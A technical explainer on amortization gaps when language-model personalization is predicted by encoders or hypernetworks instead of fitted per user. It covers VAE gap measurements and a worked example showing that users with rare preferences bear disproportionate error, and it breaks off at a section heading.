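# Amortization gaps in predicted personalization, and which users they affect

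## How a system predicts a user's adaptation instead of fitting it

Personalizing a language model means changing the behavior of a shared model to suit one person. For example, someone who has tagged about fifty films with labels such as "dark comedy" or "based on a book" may want a model to tag the next film the way they would. The provider can train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on these examples and attach it to the model whenever this person makes a request. Alternatively, it can feed the examples to a second neural network that outputs the adapter directly. The provider trained that network earlier on many other people's histories, and does no training on this person's examples.

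A system can adapt to a user by per-user fitting, which runs a separate optimization for each person, or by predicted personalization, which uses one shared network, the predictor, to output each person's adaptation. Predicted personalization is an instance of what statisticians call amortized inference, in which one learned mapping replaces the separate optimizations and the computation spent learning it is spread across all cases. Engineers usually call the predictor an encoder if it outputs a vector and a hypernetwork if it outputs another network's weights. The predictor's output may serve a given person worse than the best adaptation of the same kind would, and this shortfall is called the amortization gap.

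### What the system adapts

A user adaptation is any set of numbers that makes the shared model behave differently for one user. It can be a latent vector, which is a list of numbers without preassigned meanings that the model receives alongside its input. It can also be a steering vector, which the system adds to the model's internal activations, or a set of weights on ready-made scoring functions. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) describe a person's taste as a weighted sum of base functions that everyone shares, and infer the weights from ten of the person's responses.

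The largest adaptations in common use are LoRA adapters. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix $W$ of the model frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer and $h$ its output. If $W$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, then $B$ is $d_{out}$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $d_{in}$, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 8. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports reducing the number of trainable parameters for GPT-3 by up to 10,000 times, with no added delay when the model runs.

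Other systems adapt a reward model. This is a model that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$, which developers then use to train a language model or to pick the best of several candidate responses. The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

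The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73 percent. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 100 and 50 give the same probability as scores of 50 and 0, as Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) note in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*.

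A single $r$ for all users cannot represent two people who make opposite choices on the same pair of responses. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that the fitted probability of preferring one response in a pair then equals the share of recorded choices that favored it. Personalized reward models therefore let the score depend on the user, written $r(x,y,u)$ in *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The simplest approach is to train a separate reward model on each user's own choices. The methods below differ mainly in how they give the model information about $u$ and in whether a new user has to wait for training.

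### Fitting one user at a time

One PEFT Per User, or OPPU, is per-user fitting in its plainest form. (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family to which LoRA belongs.) Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, first tune a base model on the task with other people's data, so that it knows what, say, a film tag is. They then freeze that model and train one adapter on the history of the target user:

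$$\Delta W_u^{*} = \arg\min_{\Delta W} \mathcal{L}\big(\Psi \oplus \Delta W,\ \mathcal{H}_u\big)$$

$\Psi$ stands for the frozen model, $\oplus$ for attaching the adapter, and $\mathcal{H}_u$ for the user's history. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model gives low probability to what the user wrote or chose. If the history has no question-and-answer form, as with a plain list of tweets, the adapter learns to predict the next word fragment of the text. The minimization runs from scratch for every user. Tan and colleagues tested OPPU on the 100 users with the longest histories in each task, so their results describe people with plenty of data to fit. The average history ranged from about 56 past items in film tagging to about 960 in product rating.

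Li and colleagues store much less per person. Their method, P-RLHF (personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback), learns an embedding for each user ID, which is a short series of vectors that the system puts before the prompt as if they were words. In one version, the embedding of user $i$ is $e_i = e_0 + o_i$, where $e_0$ is shared by everyone and $o_i$ is a personal offset. In another, it is $e_i = V w_i$, where $V$ holds a few cluster vectors common to all users and $w_i$ holds the user's mixing weights. Training adjusts the embeddings and the language model together on preference data. Part of the loss uses the person's own embedding and part uses the generic $e_0$.

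A user who arrives after training has no entry in that table. P-RLHF gives them $e_0$, and so an unpersonalized response, unless they have written a description of themselves that the model can use as ordinary text. Even if they go on to make a hundred choices, their embedding stays at $e_0$ until someone retrains the system. A predictor takes data about the user as input instead of looking up their identity, so it has something to work with even when the user is new.

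### Predicting a latent vector from a few choices

Variational preference learning (VPL), a method developed by Poddar and colleagues, takes as input a small number of choices made by one user, between one and eight in the language experiments.

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt with its response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. These embeddings stay fixed.
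2. A small network, the pair encoder, combines the two embeddings of each labeled pair $i$ into one vector $h_i$.
3. A self-attention layer, in which each $h_i$ can weigh the others, pools the set into the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over a latent vector $z$.
4. The system draws a $z$ from this Gaussian, joins it to the embedding of a new response, and passes the two through the reward model to get a score.

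The Bradley-Terry formula applies as before, with $r(x,y,z)$ in place of $r(x,y)$. Encoder and reward model train together, and for each user they maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(\text{choice} \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid \text{choices})\ \|\ p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when $z$ makes the user's choices predictable. The second penalizes the distance between the encoder's Gaussian $q$ and a fixed or learned prior $p(z)$, with weight $\beta$. In the language experiments, $\beta$ was 0.0001 on one dataset and zero on the other, UltraFeedback-P. Without the penalty, little in the training objective keeps the Gaussian wide when there is little evidence, so its width on UltraFeedback-P is a doubtful measure of how much uncertainty the evidence warrants.

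In the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P, one simulated user always prefers the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two agreed, so a shared reward model could do no better than chance. A shared model built on GPT-2 predicted 49.8 percent of their choices, and VPL predicted 74.8 percent. This shows that a few choices can carry usable information through $z$, but two users are too few to show that the result holds across a population.

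*POPI* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) mistakenly lists VPL among methods that need optimization for each user. When a new user answers some questions, VPL runs its encoder forward once and changes no weights. It fits *POPI*'s own general scheme, in which a function $f$ infers a representation $z = f(s)$ from the user's signals $s$, and a generator $g$ produces the response $g(x, z)$. In *POPI*'s system, $z$ is a written summary of the user's preferences, so a different language model can use it too.

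### Predicting from examples in context

Group preference optimization (GPO) does not use a separate latent vector. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) add a second transformer (the type of network behind current language models) alongside the base model and train it to fill in the missing answers in partly completed questionnaires. Each item pairs $x_i$, the embedding of a question and one of its possible answers, with $y_i$, the degree to which a group favors that answer. A group can be a country, a demographic category or one individual.

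Each training step picks a group at random and splits its $n$ items into $m$ context items, whose scores the transformer receives, and $n - m$ targets, whose scores it has to supply. Training maximizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g,m}\Big[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(y_i^g \mid x_{1:n}^g,\ y_{1:m}^g\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the transformer's weights. This is meta-training: over many groups, the network learns how to generalize from a few labeled examples of any group. Two choices in the architecture follow from the task. Zhao and colleagues leave out the positional encodings that normally tell a transformer the order of its inputs, because the order of survey answers carries no information. They also restrict attention so that a target can draw on the context items and not on the other targets.

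For a new group, the system runs a transformer forward on 15 or 20 context examples, without a gradient step. The user adaptation consists of the activations those examples produce inside the network, which must be recomputed or kept in memory for later requests. The transformer's predicted scores can be used to rank candidate responses or replace a reward model.

### Predicting a whole adapter

*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Profile-to-PEFT, which outputs a LoRA adapter. OPPU fits the same kind of adapter, so researchers can compare the two methods directly. In Profile-to-PEFT, the base language model summarizes the user's history, and a search routine adds the past items most relevant to the current request, two by default. A frozen embedding model turns this text profile into a single vector $e_u$.

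The hypernetwork also needs to know which of the model's many weight matrices it is supposed to adapt. For module $m$ in layer $l$, the system therefore extends the profile vector with two learned embeddings, one for the type of module and one for the depth of the layer:

$$\phi^{m,l} = \big(e_u,\ E_{mod}(m),\ E_{dep}(l)\big)$$

A plain feed-forward network maps $\phi^{m,l}$ to a list of numbers, which the system splits and reshapes into the matrices $A$ and $B$ for that position. The network processes all positions in one batch, so a single forward pass produces the complete adapter. In the experiments, the adapters had rank 8 and modified the query and value projection matrices in each attention layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters.

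This hypernetwork gets all its information about a person from one embedding of one text. If the summary leaves out a habit and the search does not retrieve an example of it, the adapter cannot reflect it. The retrieved items also make the profile depend on the request, so the same person can get slightly different adapters for two films. With retrieval switched off, each user gets one adapter.

Newer designs use more of the user's raw history. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) feed a user's actual examples to the language model already on the phone. They attach a separate LoRA to that model so that it works as an embedder. The resulting vector passes through a narrow layer whose values are coefficients on a learned set of matrices, so every adapter is a mixture of the same matrices. The hypernetwork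 in *WASP* (2026) attends to the history token by token while it builds the adapter, instead of using a single profile vector.

### An average over users

Tan and colleagues train the hypernetwork of Profile-to-PEFT, with weights $\theta$, to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{SFT}\big(\Psi \oplus \mathrm{Gen}_\theta(p_u^{<t}),\ \mathcal{H}_u^{\geq t}\big)\Big]$$

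The inner part of the objective is the loss for one user. The hypernetwork $\mathrm{Gen}_\theta$ generates an adapter from $p_u^{<t}$, the profile of what the user did before time $t$, and the system attaches this adapter to the frozen model $\Psi$. The fine-tuning loss $\mathcal{L}_{SFT}$ then measures how well the adapted model predicts what the user did afterwards. Training uses no fitted adapters as targets. The outer part, $\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}$, averages the loss over the training population $\mathcal{U}$.

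OPPU solves a separate minimization for each user, whereas this objective has a single minimization for all users. Suppose that, in a population of 1,000, a change to $\theta$ lowers the loss by 0.1 for 950 people and raises it by 1 for the other 50. The average loss falls by 0.045, so the change improves the objective. The network can avoid this trade if the 50 users' profiles look different from the rest and it is flexible enough to give them their own adapters without raising anyone's loss. But the objective doesn't require this, and the smaller the group, the less such adapters lower the average loss. VPL and GPO average over users or groups in the same way.

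The published training runs give users in small datasets somewhat more weight than users in large ones. Each batch mixes four tasks, which the system samples in proportion to the square root of their dataset sizes.

### What prediction saves

A provider can do the computation for personalization once overall, once per user, or at every request, a division that Augenstein and colleagues use to compare methods. Putting a person's history into the prompt requires almost no setup per user, but the model has to process the history again at each request. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a request took an average of 462 milliseconds with the full history in the prompt, 40 with a generated adapter, and 32 with the base model alone. Fitting an adapter also keeps requests fast, but it requires separate training for each user. With a hypernetwork, most of the computation happens in a single training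 run at the start.

Training Profile-to-PEFT took 27,167 seconds, about seven and a half hours. It then took 0.57 seconds to predict each adapter, while OPPU took 20.44 seconds per user to fit a LoRA adapter and 18.78 seconds for its fastest variant, which tunes a soft prompt. Tan and colleagues put the break-even point at 1,450 users. That figure matches the soft-prompt variant; the same timings give about 1,370 for LoRA fitting. For a million users processed one after another, LoRA fitting would take about 237 days and prediction under seven. The difference grows if a provider updates adaptations as users' histories change, because each update repeats the per-user computation.

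Fitting is sometimes infeasible. Zhao and colleagues ran their per-person baselines on only one of fifteen surveys, because training separately for about a thousand individuals was impractical. On a phone, the obstacle is memory. According to Augenstein and colleagues, the compressed weights of one typical phone model take up 3.2 gigabytes on devices with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory in total, and fine-tuning needs far more memory than running the model. A phone can run a forward pass through a hypernetwork, and the person's history never has to leave the device.

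Predicting an adapter with a hypernetwork takes less computation than fitting one because it skips the optimization, but this also removes a check on how well the adapter suits the user. Fitting measures the loss on the user's own data at every step and changes the adapter to reduce it. A hypernetwork returns an adapter of the right shape for any profile, whether or not it suits the user.

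## What the amortization gap is and how large it can be for one user

Researchers first measured amortization gaps in variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that learn to compress images or other data into latent vectors and reconstruct the data from them. A VAE's encoder takes one image and outputs a distribution over its latent vector in a single pass. VPL's encoder does the same with a user's choices, and much of the theory therefore applies with users in place of images.

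### How far an inferred distribution is from the right one

Let $x$ be the data about one case and $z$ its latent vector. The model contains a prior $p(z)$, which gives the probability of each $z$ before any data arrive, and a likelihood $p(x \mid z)$, which gives the probability of the data for a known $z$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

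The posterior is the ideal output for an encoder, because it contains everything that the data and the prior imply about $z$. But the integral runs over all possible latent vectors, and with a neural network inside it there is usually no way to compute it exactly. Variational inference therefore chooses a family $\mathcal{Q}$ of simple distributions, often Gaussians, and looks for the member $q$ that is closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

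$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose an encoder assigns a 50 percent probability to a user preferring short answers to long ones, while the posterior probability is 90 percent. The divergence is then $0.5 \log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \log(0.5/0.1)$, or 0.51 nats. Nats are the units for natural logarithms, and a difference of one nat in log probability is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37 nats, so the divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be.

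The posterior appears in this formula too, so the divergence is no easier to compute than the posterior itself. The way around this starts from the identity $\log p(x) = \log p(x,z) - \log p(z \mid x)$, which holds for every $z$. Adding and subtracting $\log q(z)$ and averaging over $q$ gives

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z)}\right]}_{\mathcal{L}[q]} + D_{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

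The term $\mathcal{L}[q]$ is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It contains only quantities that a computer can evaluate or estimate by sampling. Since the divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds $\log p(x)$. Since $\log p(x)$ does not depend on $q$, raising the ELBO by one nat lowers the divergence between $q$ and the posterior by one nat.

The ELBO also equals the expected log-likelihood minus the divergence of $q$ from the prior. This is VPL's training objective with the weight $\beta$ set to 1. Poddar and colleagues used much smaller weights. With these weights, the objective is no longer a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, so it is safer to measure the gap by the loss on a user's data than by the training objective.

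### Splitting the error in two

Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, write the predicted parameters of $q$ as $\lambda = \mathrm{enc}(x; \phi)$, where the encoder's weights $\phi$ are the same for all cases. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, asked how much this sharing costs. Let $q$ be the encoder's output for a case and $q^*$ the member of $\mathcal{Q}$ with the highest ELBO for that case. Then

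$$\underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{inference gap}} = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

The approximation gap is the error of the best available distribution, $q^*$. For example, even the best-fitting Gaussian cannot match a posterior with two separate peaks. The amortization gap is the additional error from using the encoder's output, $q$, instead of $q^*$. It cannot be negative, because $q^*$ is by definition at least as good as $q$ on the same objective.

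To measure the two parts, Cremer and colleagues discarded the encoder's output for each image and optimized a new mean and variance from scratch, starting at the prior, until the ELBO stopped improving. They estimated $\log p(x)$ separately with two sampling methods and kept the higher value. Because the per-image optimization is slow, they did this for 1,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST), 1,000 of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 100 simplified color photographs (3-bit CIFAR). With Gaussian distributions, the average gaps in nats were:

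| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Inference gap | Share due to amortization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 | 58% |
| 3-bit CIFAR | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 | 72% |

The amortization gap is the more reliable of the two components because the estimate of $\log p(x)$ cancels out of it. If the per-image optimization did not reach the optimum, the real amortization gap is larger than the table shows.

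The gap depended heavily on the encoder. Increasing each hidden layer from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. In another experiment, Cremer and colleagues kept a trained decoder fixed and gave it a new encoder with no hidden layers, which can only compute linear functions of the pixels. The amortization gap then accounted for 43.22 of the 45.13 nats of error. The best Gaussian for each image was within two nats of the posterior, but the encoder did not find it.

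A richer family of distributions did not reliably reduce the amortization gap. On the CIFAR images, a more flexible family cut the approximation gap from 14.75 to 1.60 nats but raised the amortization gap from 37.47 to 42.12 nats. With the linear encoder, however, flexible families reduced the amortization gap to about 13 nats. Cremer and colleagues attribute this reduction to the families' additional trainable parameters, which in effect give the encoder more capacity.

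All these figures are averages, and a single case can be much worse. Cremer and colleagues also trained a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space, so that they could plot the posteriors, and picked four digits with different kinds of error. For one digit, the encoder's Gaussian hardly overlapped with the posterior. Because they picked this digit as an illustration, it shows that such failures occur but not how often.

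These measurements are eight years old and come from small networks, but newer work has also found a gap. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset for which they knew the true decoder, and kept that decoder fixed. An encoder with two hidden units reached an ELBO of -7.83. Adding a hypernetwork that adjusts the encoder's weights for each input raised the ELBO to -6.36. Since only the inference network changed, the small encoder's amortization gap was at least 1.47 nats. An ordinary encoder needed about 116 parameters to match the improved result, compared with 68 for the small encoder and hypernetwork together.

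### The gap on cases the encoder has not seen

Cremer and colleagues computed the gaps in the table on images from the encoder's training set. For a personalization service, the gaps that matter most are those for users who arrive after training, and a larger encoder can widen them.

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, therefore distinguish the training gap from the gap on test data. On MNIST test images, their standard model had an inference gap of 8.54 nats, and one with a larger encoder had a gap of 11.32 nats. The larger encoder also lowered the log-likelihood of the test images by half a nat. The inference gaps include the approximation gap, but Cremer and colleagues found that gap to be about the same size on training and validation images, which suggests that the extra error on new cases comes mainly from amortization.

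The amortization gap is commonly defined by only one of its causes. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, attributes it to the limited expressivity of the shared function, which a bigger network can remedy. But an encoder that is expressive enough can still output the wrong distribution on new cases because it has learned the training cases too closely.

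Shu and colleagues instead restricted the encoder. In one method, they added random noise to its input during training, so that it had to give similar outputs for similar inputs. This reduced the test inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats on MNIST and from 28.90 to 23.40 on a set of object silhouettes. On OMNIGLOT, a collection of handwritten characters, the gap rose from 12.03 to 12.56, although the log-likelihood of the test data improved on all three datasets.

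They also derived what the noise does. If the encoder is flexible enough and every posterior lies in the chosen family, the best encoder under noise outputs

$$\eta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x, x_i)\,\eta_i$$

where $\eta_i$ are the parameters of the right posterior for training case $i$, and the weights $w$ sum to one and are larger for training cases that resemble $x$. The encoder thus averages over a case's neighbors, and more noise widens the neighborhood until every case gets the same output. For a predictor of user adaptations, this is borrowing from similar users. It reduces the error from a user's own noisy data, but it pulls the adaptation toward other people's tastes, and this does harm if those tastes are different.

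### Gaps that no encoder can close

Could a sufficiently large encoder with unlimited training eliminate the gap? Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, show that this depends on the structure of the model. A shared function gives identical outputs for identical inputs, whereas separate optimization is free to give two cases with the same data different distributions. The gap can close only if some function $f$ satisfies

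$$f(x_n) = \nu_n^* \quad \text{for every case } n$$

where $\nu_n^*$ are the parameters that separate optimization would find. Margossian and Blei call this an ideal inference function.

They prove that one exists for simple hierarchical models. Applied to users, such a model draws each person's taste independently from the population, and each person's data depend only on that taste and on parameters shared by everyone. One user's best distribution therefore differs from another's only because their data differ. The VAEs in the 2018 experiments have this structure, so in principle a suitable encoder could have closed their gaps on the training data. Margossian and Blei demonstrated this with a similar model of 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, where an encoder with 64 units in each hidden layer did as well as optimizing each image's distribution separately.

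For other models, the encoder needs more input. In one time series model, each latent variable depends on the previous observation $x_{n-1}$ as well as on $x_n$. An encoder that received only $x_n$ did not close the amortization gap even with 20 units per layer, while an encoder that received both observations needed only four.

For some models, no such extension works. In a hidden Markov model, each latent state depends on the one before it, so every observation in the series is relevant to every state, to varying degrees. Margossian and Blei prove that for some of these models no function, however expressive, can give the right answer for every state from only part of the data. The function would need the entire dataset as input, which leaves nothing to amortize. A person whose taste drifts over the years resembles this case. If a predictor receives only last month's choices, adding layers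 cannot supply the missing information from earlier choices.

A similar limit applies when a system compresses the user's data before the data reach the predictor. In Profile-to-PEFT, two people with different histories but nearly the same profile embedding get nearly the same adapter, even if fitting each adapter separately would have produced quite different ones. Enlarging the hypernetwork does not help, because its input no longer contains the difference.

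Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, gives a mathematical example of this. A neural process is a network that, like GPO, predicts new answers from a set of labeled examples. The version Young analyzes averages the features of the examples into one vector. The correct uncertainty about the latent variable depends on averages of products of features, which can't be recovered from the averages of the features themselves. No encoder working from this vector can remove the resulting amortization gap. If the network averages the products as well, the gap becomes much smaller and shrinks faster as examples accumulate. An amortization gap can therefore come from how the network summarizes the examples, even when it looks like an inherent limit of prediction.

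### Why a small gap can mislead

So far the model has been a fixed standard against which to judge the encoder. In practice, developers usually train the two together, and the model adapts to the encoder's weaknesses. Shu and colleagues write the joint objective as

$$\max_\theta \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] - \min_f\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x)\big)\big] \Big)$$

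where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $f$ for the encoder. The second term penalizes a model for having posteriors that a shared encoder cannot match. One way to reduce the penalty is a better encoder. Another is a simpler model that no longer makes the distinctions the encoder gets wrong.

The extreme case is posterior collapse, in which the model ignores the latent vector $z$. The data then carry no information about $z$, so the posterior equals the prior, and an encoder that outputs the prior for everyone has an amortization gap of zero. A personalization system in this state would not personalize at all. A small gap is therefore a good result only if the adapted model also beats the non-personalized baseline.

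In *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, Rohleff and Schropp (2026) study a version of this problem in drug research, where an encoder reads one patient's measurements and predicts that patient's parameters in a model of how the body handles a drug. If the algorithm maximizes only the ELBO, its estimates of the population parameters are generally not the most likely ones, because the inference gap varies with those parameters. To correct this, they draw samples from the encoder's distribution and reweight them by how well they fit the patient's data. They prove that the population estimates then converge to stationary points of the true likelihood, even if the encoder is poorly trained. This guarantee covers only the population parameters, so the encoder's output for a particular patient may still be inaccurate.

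### Carrying the gap over to users

For a personalization system, let $\ell_u(a)$ be the loss of the model with adaptation $a$ on data from user $u$. The contrast between one minimization per user and a single one for the whole population then becomes an inequality, in which $f_\theta$ is the predictor:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\min_a \ell_u(a)\Big] \;\le\; \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[\ell_u(f_\theta(x_u))\big]$$

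*Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2019) describes the gap as the result of moving the optimization outside the average. The inequality is not specific to latent vectors. It also holds for networks that generate LoRA adapters, which *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) places in the same line of work as amortized inference.

On the data that the optimizer uses, per-user fitting can't lose, provided the optimizer finds the minimum. But users care about the next response, so the useful comparison is on held-out data, which neither the predictor nor the optimizer has seen. Write $\hat{a}_u$ for the predicted adaptation and $\tilde{a}_u$ for the fitted one. The per-user gap is

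$$\Delta_u = \ell_u^{\text{held-out}}(\hat{a}_u) - \ell_u^{\text{held-out}}(\tilde{a}_u)$$

A positive $\Delta_u$ means the user would have been better off with per-user fitting. Comparing losses is better than comparing the adaptations themselves. With LoRA, for instance, many different pairs of matrices $A$ and $B$ have the same product, and only the product affects the model, so *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) analyzes the products instead of the separate matrices. But even a large difference between two products may have little effect on the text the model produces.

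Unlike the gap of Cremer and colleagues, $\Delta_u$ can be negative. To see why, let $a_u^*$ be the adaptation that would give the lowest expected loss on everything the user will do in the future. Nobody can observe it, but it splits the gap into two excess losses:

$$\Delta_u = \big[\ell_u(\hat{a}_u) - \ell_u(a_u^*)\big] - \big[\ell_u(\tilde{a}_u) - \ell_u(a_u^*)\big]$$

where all losses are now expected losses on new data. The first bracket is the predictor's error. The second is the error of fitting, which is large when the optimizer has only a few examples and adjusts the adaptation to their accidents. A predictor has learned from many other users which adaptations are plausible, and this protects it from the same mistake. If the protection is worth more than the predictor's own inaccuracy, the gap is negative. This is no rarity: Tan and colleagues report that Profile-to-PEFT beat per-user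 fitting on average.

### A population with two tastes

The average gap can be negative even when some users have large positive gaps. For example, suppose each user has a taste $t$, which is +1 for 95 percent of users and -1 for the other 5 percent. These values might represent a preference for detailed or brief responses. Each answer a user gives equals their taste plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1.

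The predictor reads the mean $\bar{y}$ of a user's $n$ answers and outputs an estimate of their taste. It can only compute an affine function, which is a straight line $c + b\bar{y}$. Training chooses the line that minimizes the squared error, averaged over the population. The average taste is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$, and its variance is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The noise in the mean of $n$ answers has variance $1/n$. By the standard formula for linear regression, the best line is

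$$f(\bar{y}) = 0.9 + \frac{0.19}{0.19 + 1/n}\,(\bar{y} - 0.9)$$

With five answers, the slope is $0.19/0.39$, or 0.487. If a user's five answers average -1, which is evidence for the rare taste, the predictor still outputs a nearly neutral $0.9 - 0.487 \times 1.9$, or about -0.03.

Exact inference uses the same data and the same prior. Before any answers, the odds that a user has taste +1 are 19 to 1, and $n$ answers with mean $\bar{y}$ multiply these odds by $e^{2n\bar{y}}$. Five answers that average -1 multiply them by $e^{-10}$, so the probability of taste +1 falls to 0.09 percent. Under squared error, the best output is the posterior mean, which here is $0.0009 - 0.9991$, or -0.998.

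| User's answers | Affine predictor | Exact inference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, averaging +1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Five, averaging -1 | -0.03 | -0.998 | 0.97 |
| One, equal to -1 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

With five answers, the gap between the two outputs is about 19 times larger for the rare user than for the common one. The squared loss from using the predictor is 0.946 for the rare user and 0.0026 for the common user, a ratio of about 360.

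A steeper line would be more accurate for users with the rare taste. For example, the line $f(\bar{y}) = \bar{y}$ has an expected squared error of 0.2 for everyone, while the best line has an error of 0.997 for users with the rare taste and 0.050 for the others. The steeper line would cut the rare users' error by four fifths, but it would quadruple the error of the other 95 percent because it passes on more of the noise in their answers. The population average would rise from 0.097 to 0.2, so training does not produce this line.

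This inequality requires both a limited predictor and an unequal population. If half the users had each taste, the best straight line would miss the exact answer by about 0.17 for a user averaging +1 and by the same amount for one averaging -1. With the original population, the exact posterior mean for five answers is $\tanh(1.47 + 5\bar{y})$, an S-shaped curve that a network with a single hidden unit can compute. A predictor that computed this curve would have no amortization gap for either group, even though one of them makes up only 5 percent of the population. The example shows how unevenly a gap can affect different users, but the number 19 is not an estimate for real systems, whose predictors are far more flexible.

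In the same example, the sign of the per-user gap depends on the user's taste. The simplest per-user fit ignores the population and takes the user's own mean answer as their taste, which is the line $f(\bar{y}) = \bar{y}$ again. Since the noise in a new answer adds equally to both losses, $\Delta_u$ is the difference in the errors above. It is $0.050 - 0.2 = -0.15$ for users with the common taste and $0.997 - 0.2 = +0.80$ for those with the rare one, with an average of -0.10. A developer who looked only at the average would correctly conclude that prediction beats fitting across the population, but would miss that it does much worse for one user in twenty.

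### Errors that amortization does not cause

In the last row of the table, a user has given a single answer of -1. Exact inference outputs +0.44, which has the wrong sign if the user has the rare taste (-1). This error comes from the prior, because 72 percent of users whose one answer is -1 have the common taste (+1) and happened to give an untypical answer. The predictor outputs +0.60. If the user's taste really is -1, the predictor misses by 1.60, of which 1.44 comes from the prior and only 0.16 from amortization. With five answers averaging -1, amortization accounts for nearly all of the 0.97 miss.

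How much of the error comes from amortization and how much from the prior depends on the population. Suppose tastes had the same mean and variance as before, 0.9 and 0.19, but followed a bell curve instead of taking two values. The exact posterior mean would then be a straight line, the same one the predictor uses. Margossian and Blei give a closely related Gaussian model in which an encoder needs only an affine function. For five answers averaging -1, exact inference would also output -0.03, so the amortization gap would be zero. The predictor's output and the user's data would be the same as in the two-taste population, but the whole error would now come from the prior. A poor prediction alone is therefore not enough to show that amortization is at fault.

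Noise in the user's data is another source of error that a better predictor cannot remove, and only more answers can correct it. About 4 percent of users with the rare taste will, by chance, give five answers that average -0.2 or higher. For them exact inference outputs +0.44 or more, as it did for the single answer of -1, because their answers look like those of users with the common taste.

The family of adaptations also limits how well a system can fit a user, which corresponds to the approximation gap of Cremer and colleagues. If someone likes brief answers to factual questions and long ones to personal questions, a single number for length cannot represent that preference, whether a network predicts the number or an optimizer fits it. This limit affects comparisons between published systems. The hypernetwork of Augenstein and colleagues can only produce mixtures of a shared set of matrices,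 so comparing its output with a freely fitted LoRA adapter would measure the loss from that restriction together with the loss from predicting the mixture coefficients. Measuring the prediction loss alone would require fitting the coefficients for each user while keeping the shared matrices fixed.

A predictor learns a prior from its training population, whereas a plain per-user fit uses almost no information about other users beyond what the base model contains. Part of $\Delta_u$ therefore reflects this difference in information rather than the quality of the prediction. A fairer reference would give the optimizer the same prior by penalizing adaptations that are far from those common in the population. In the two-taste example, this reference is exact inference. Compared with it, prediction loses its 0.15 advantage for the common users and is worse for both groups.

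## Users with rare preferences

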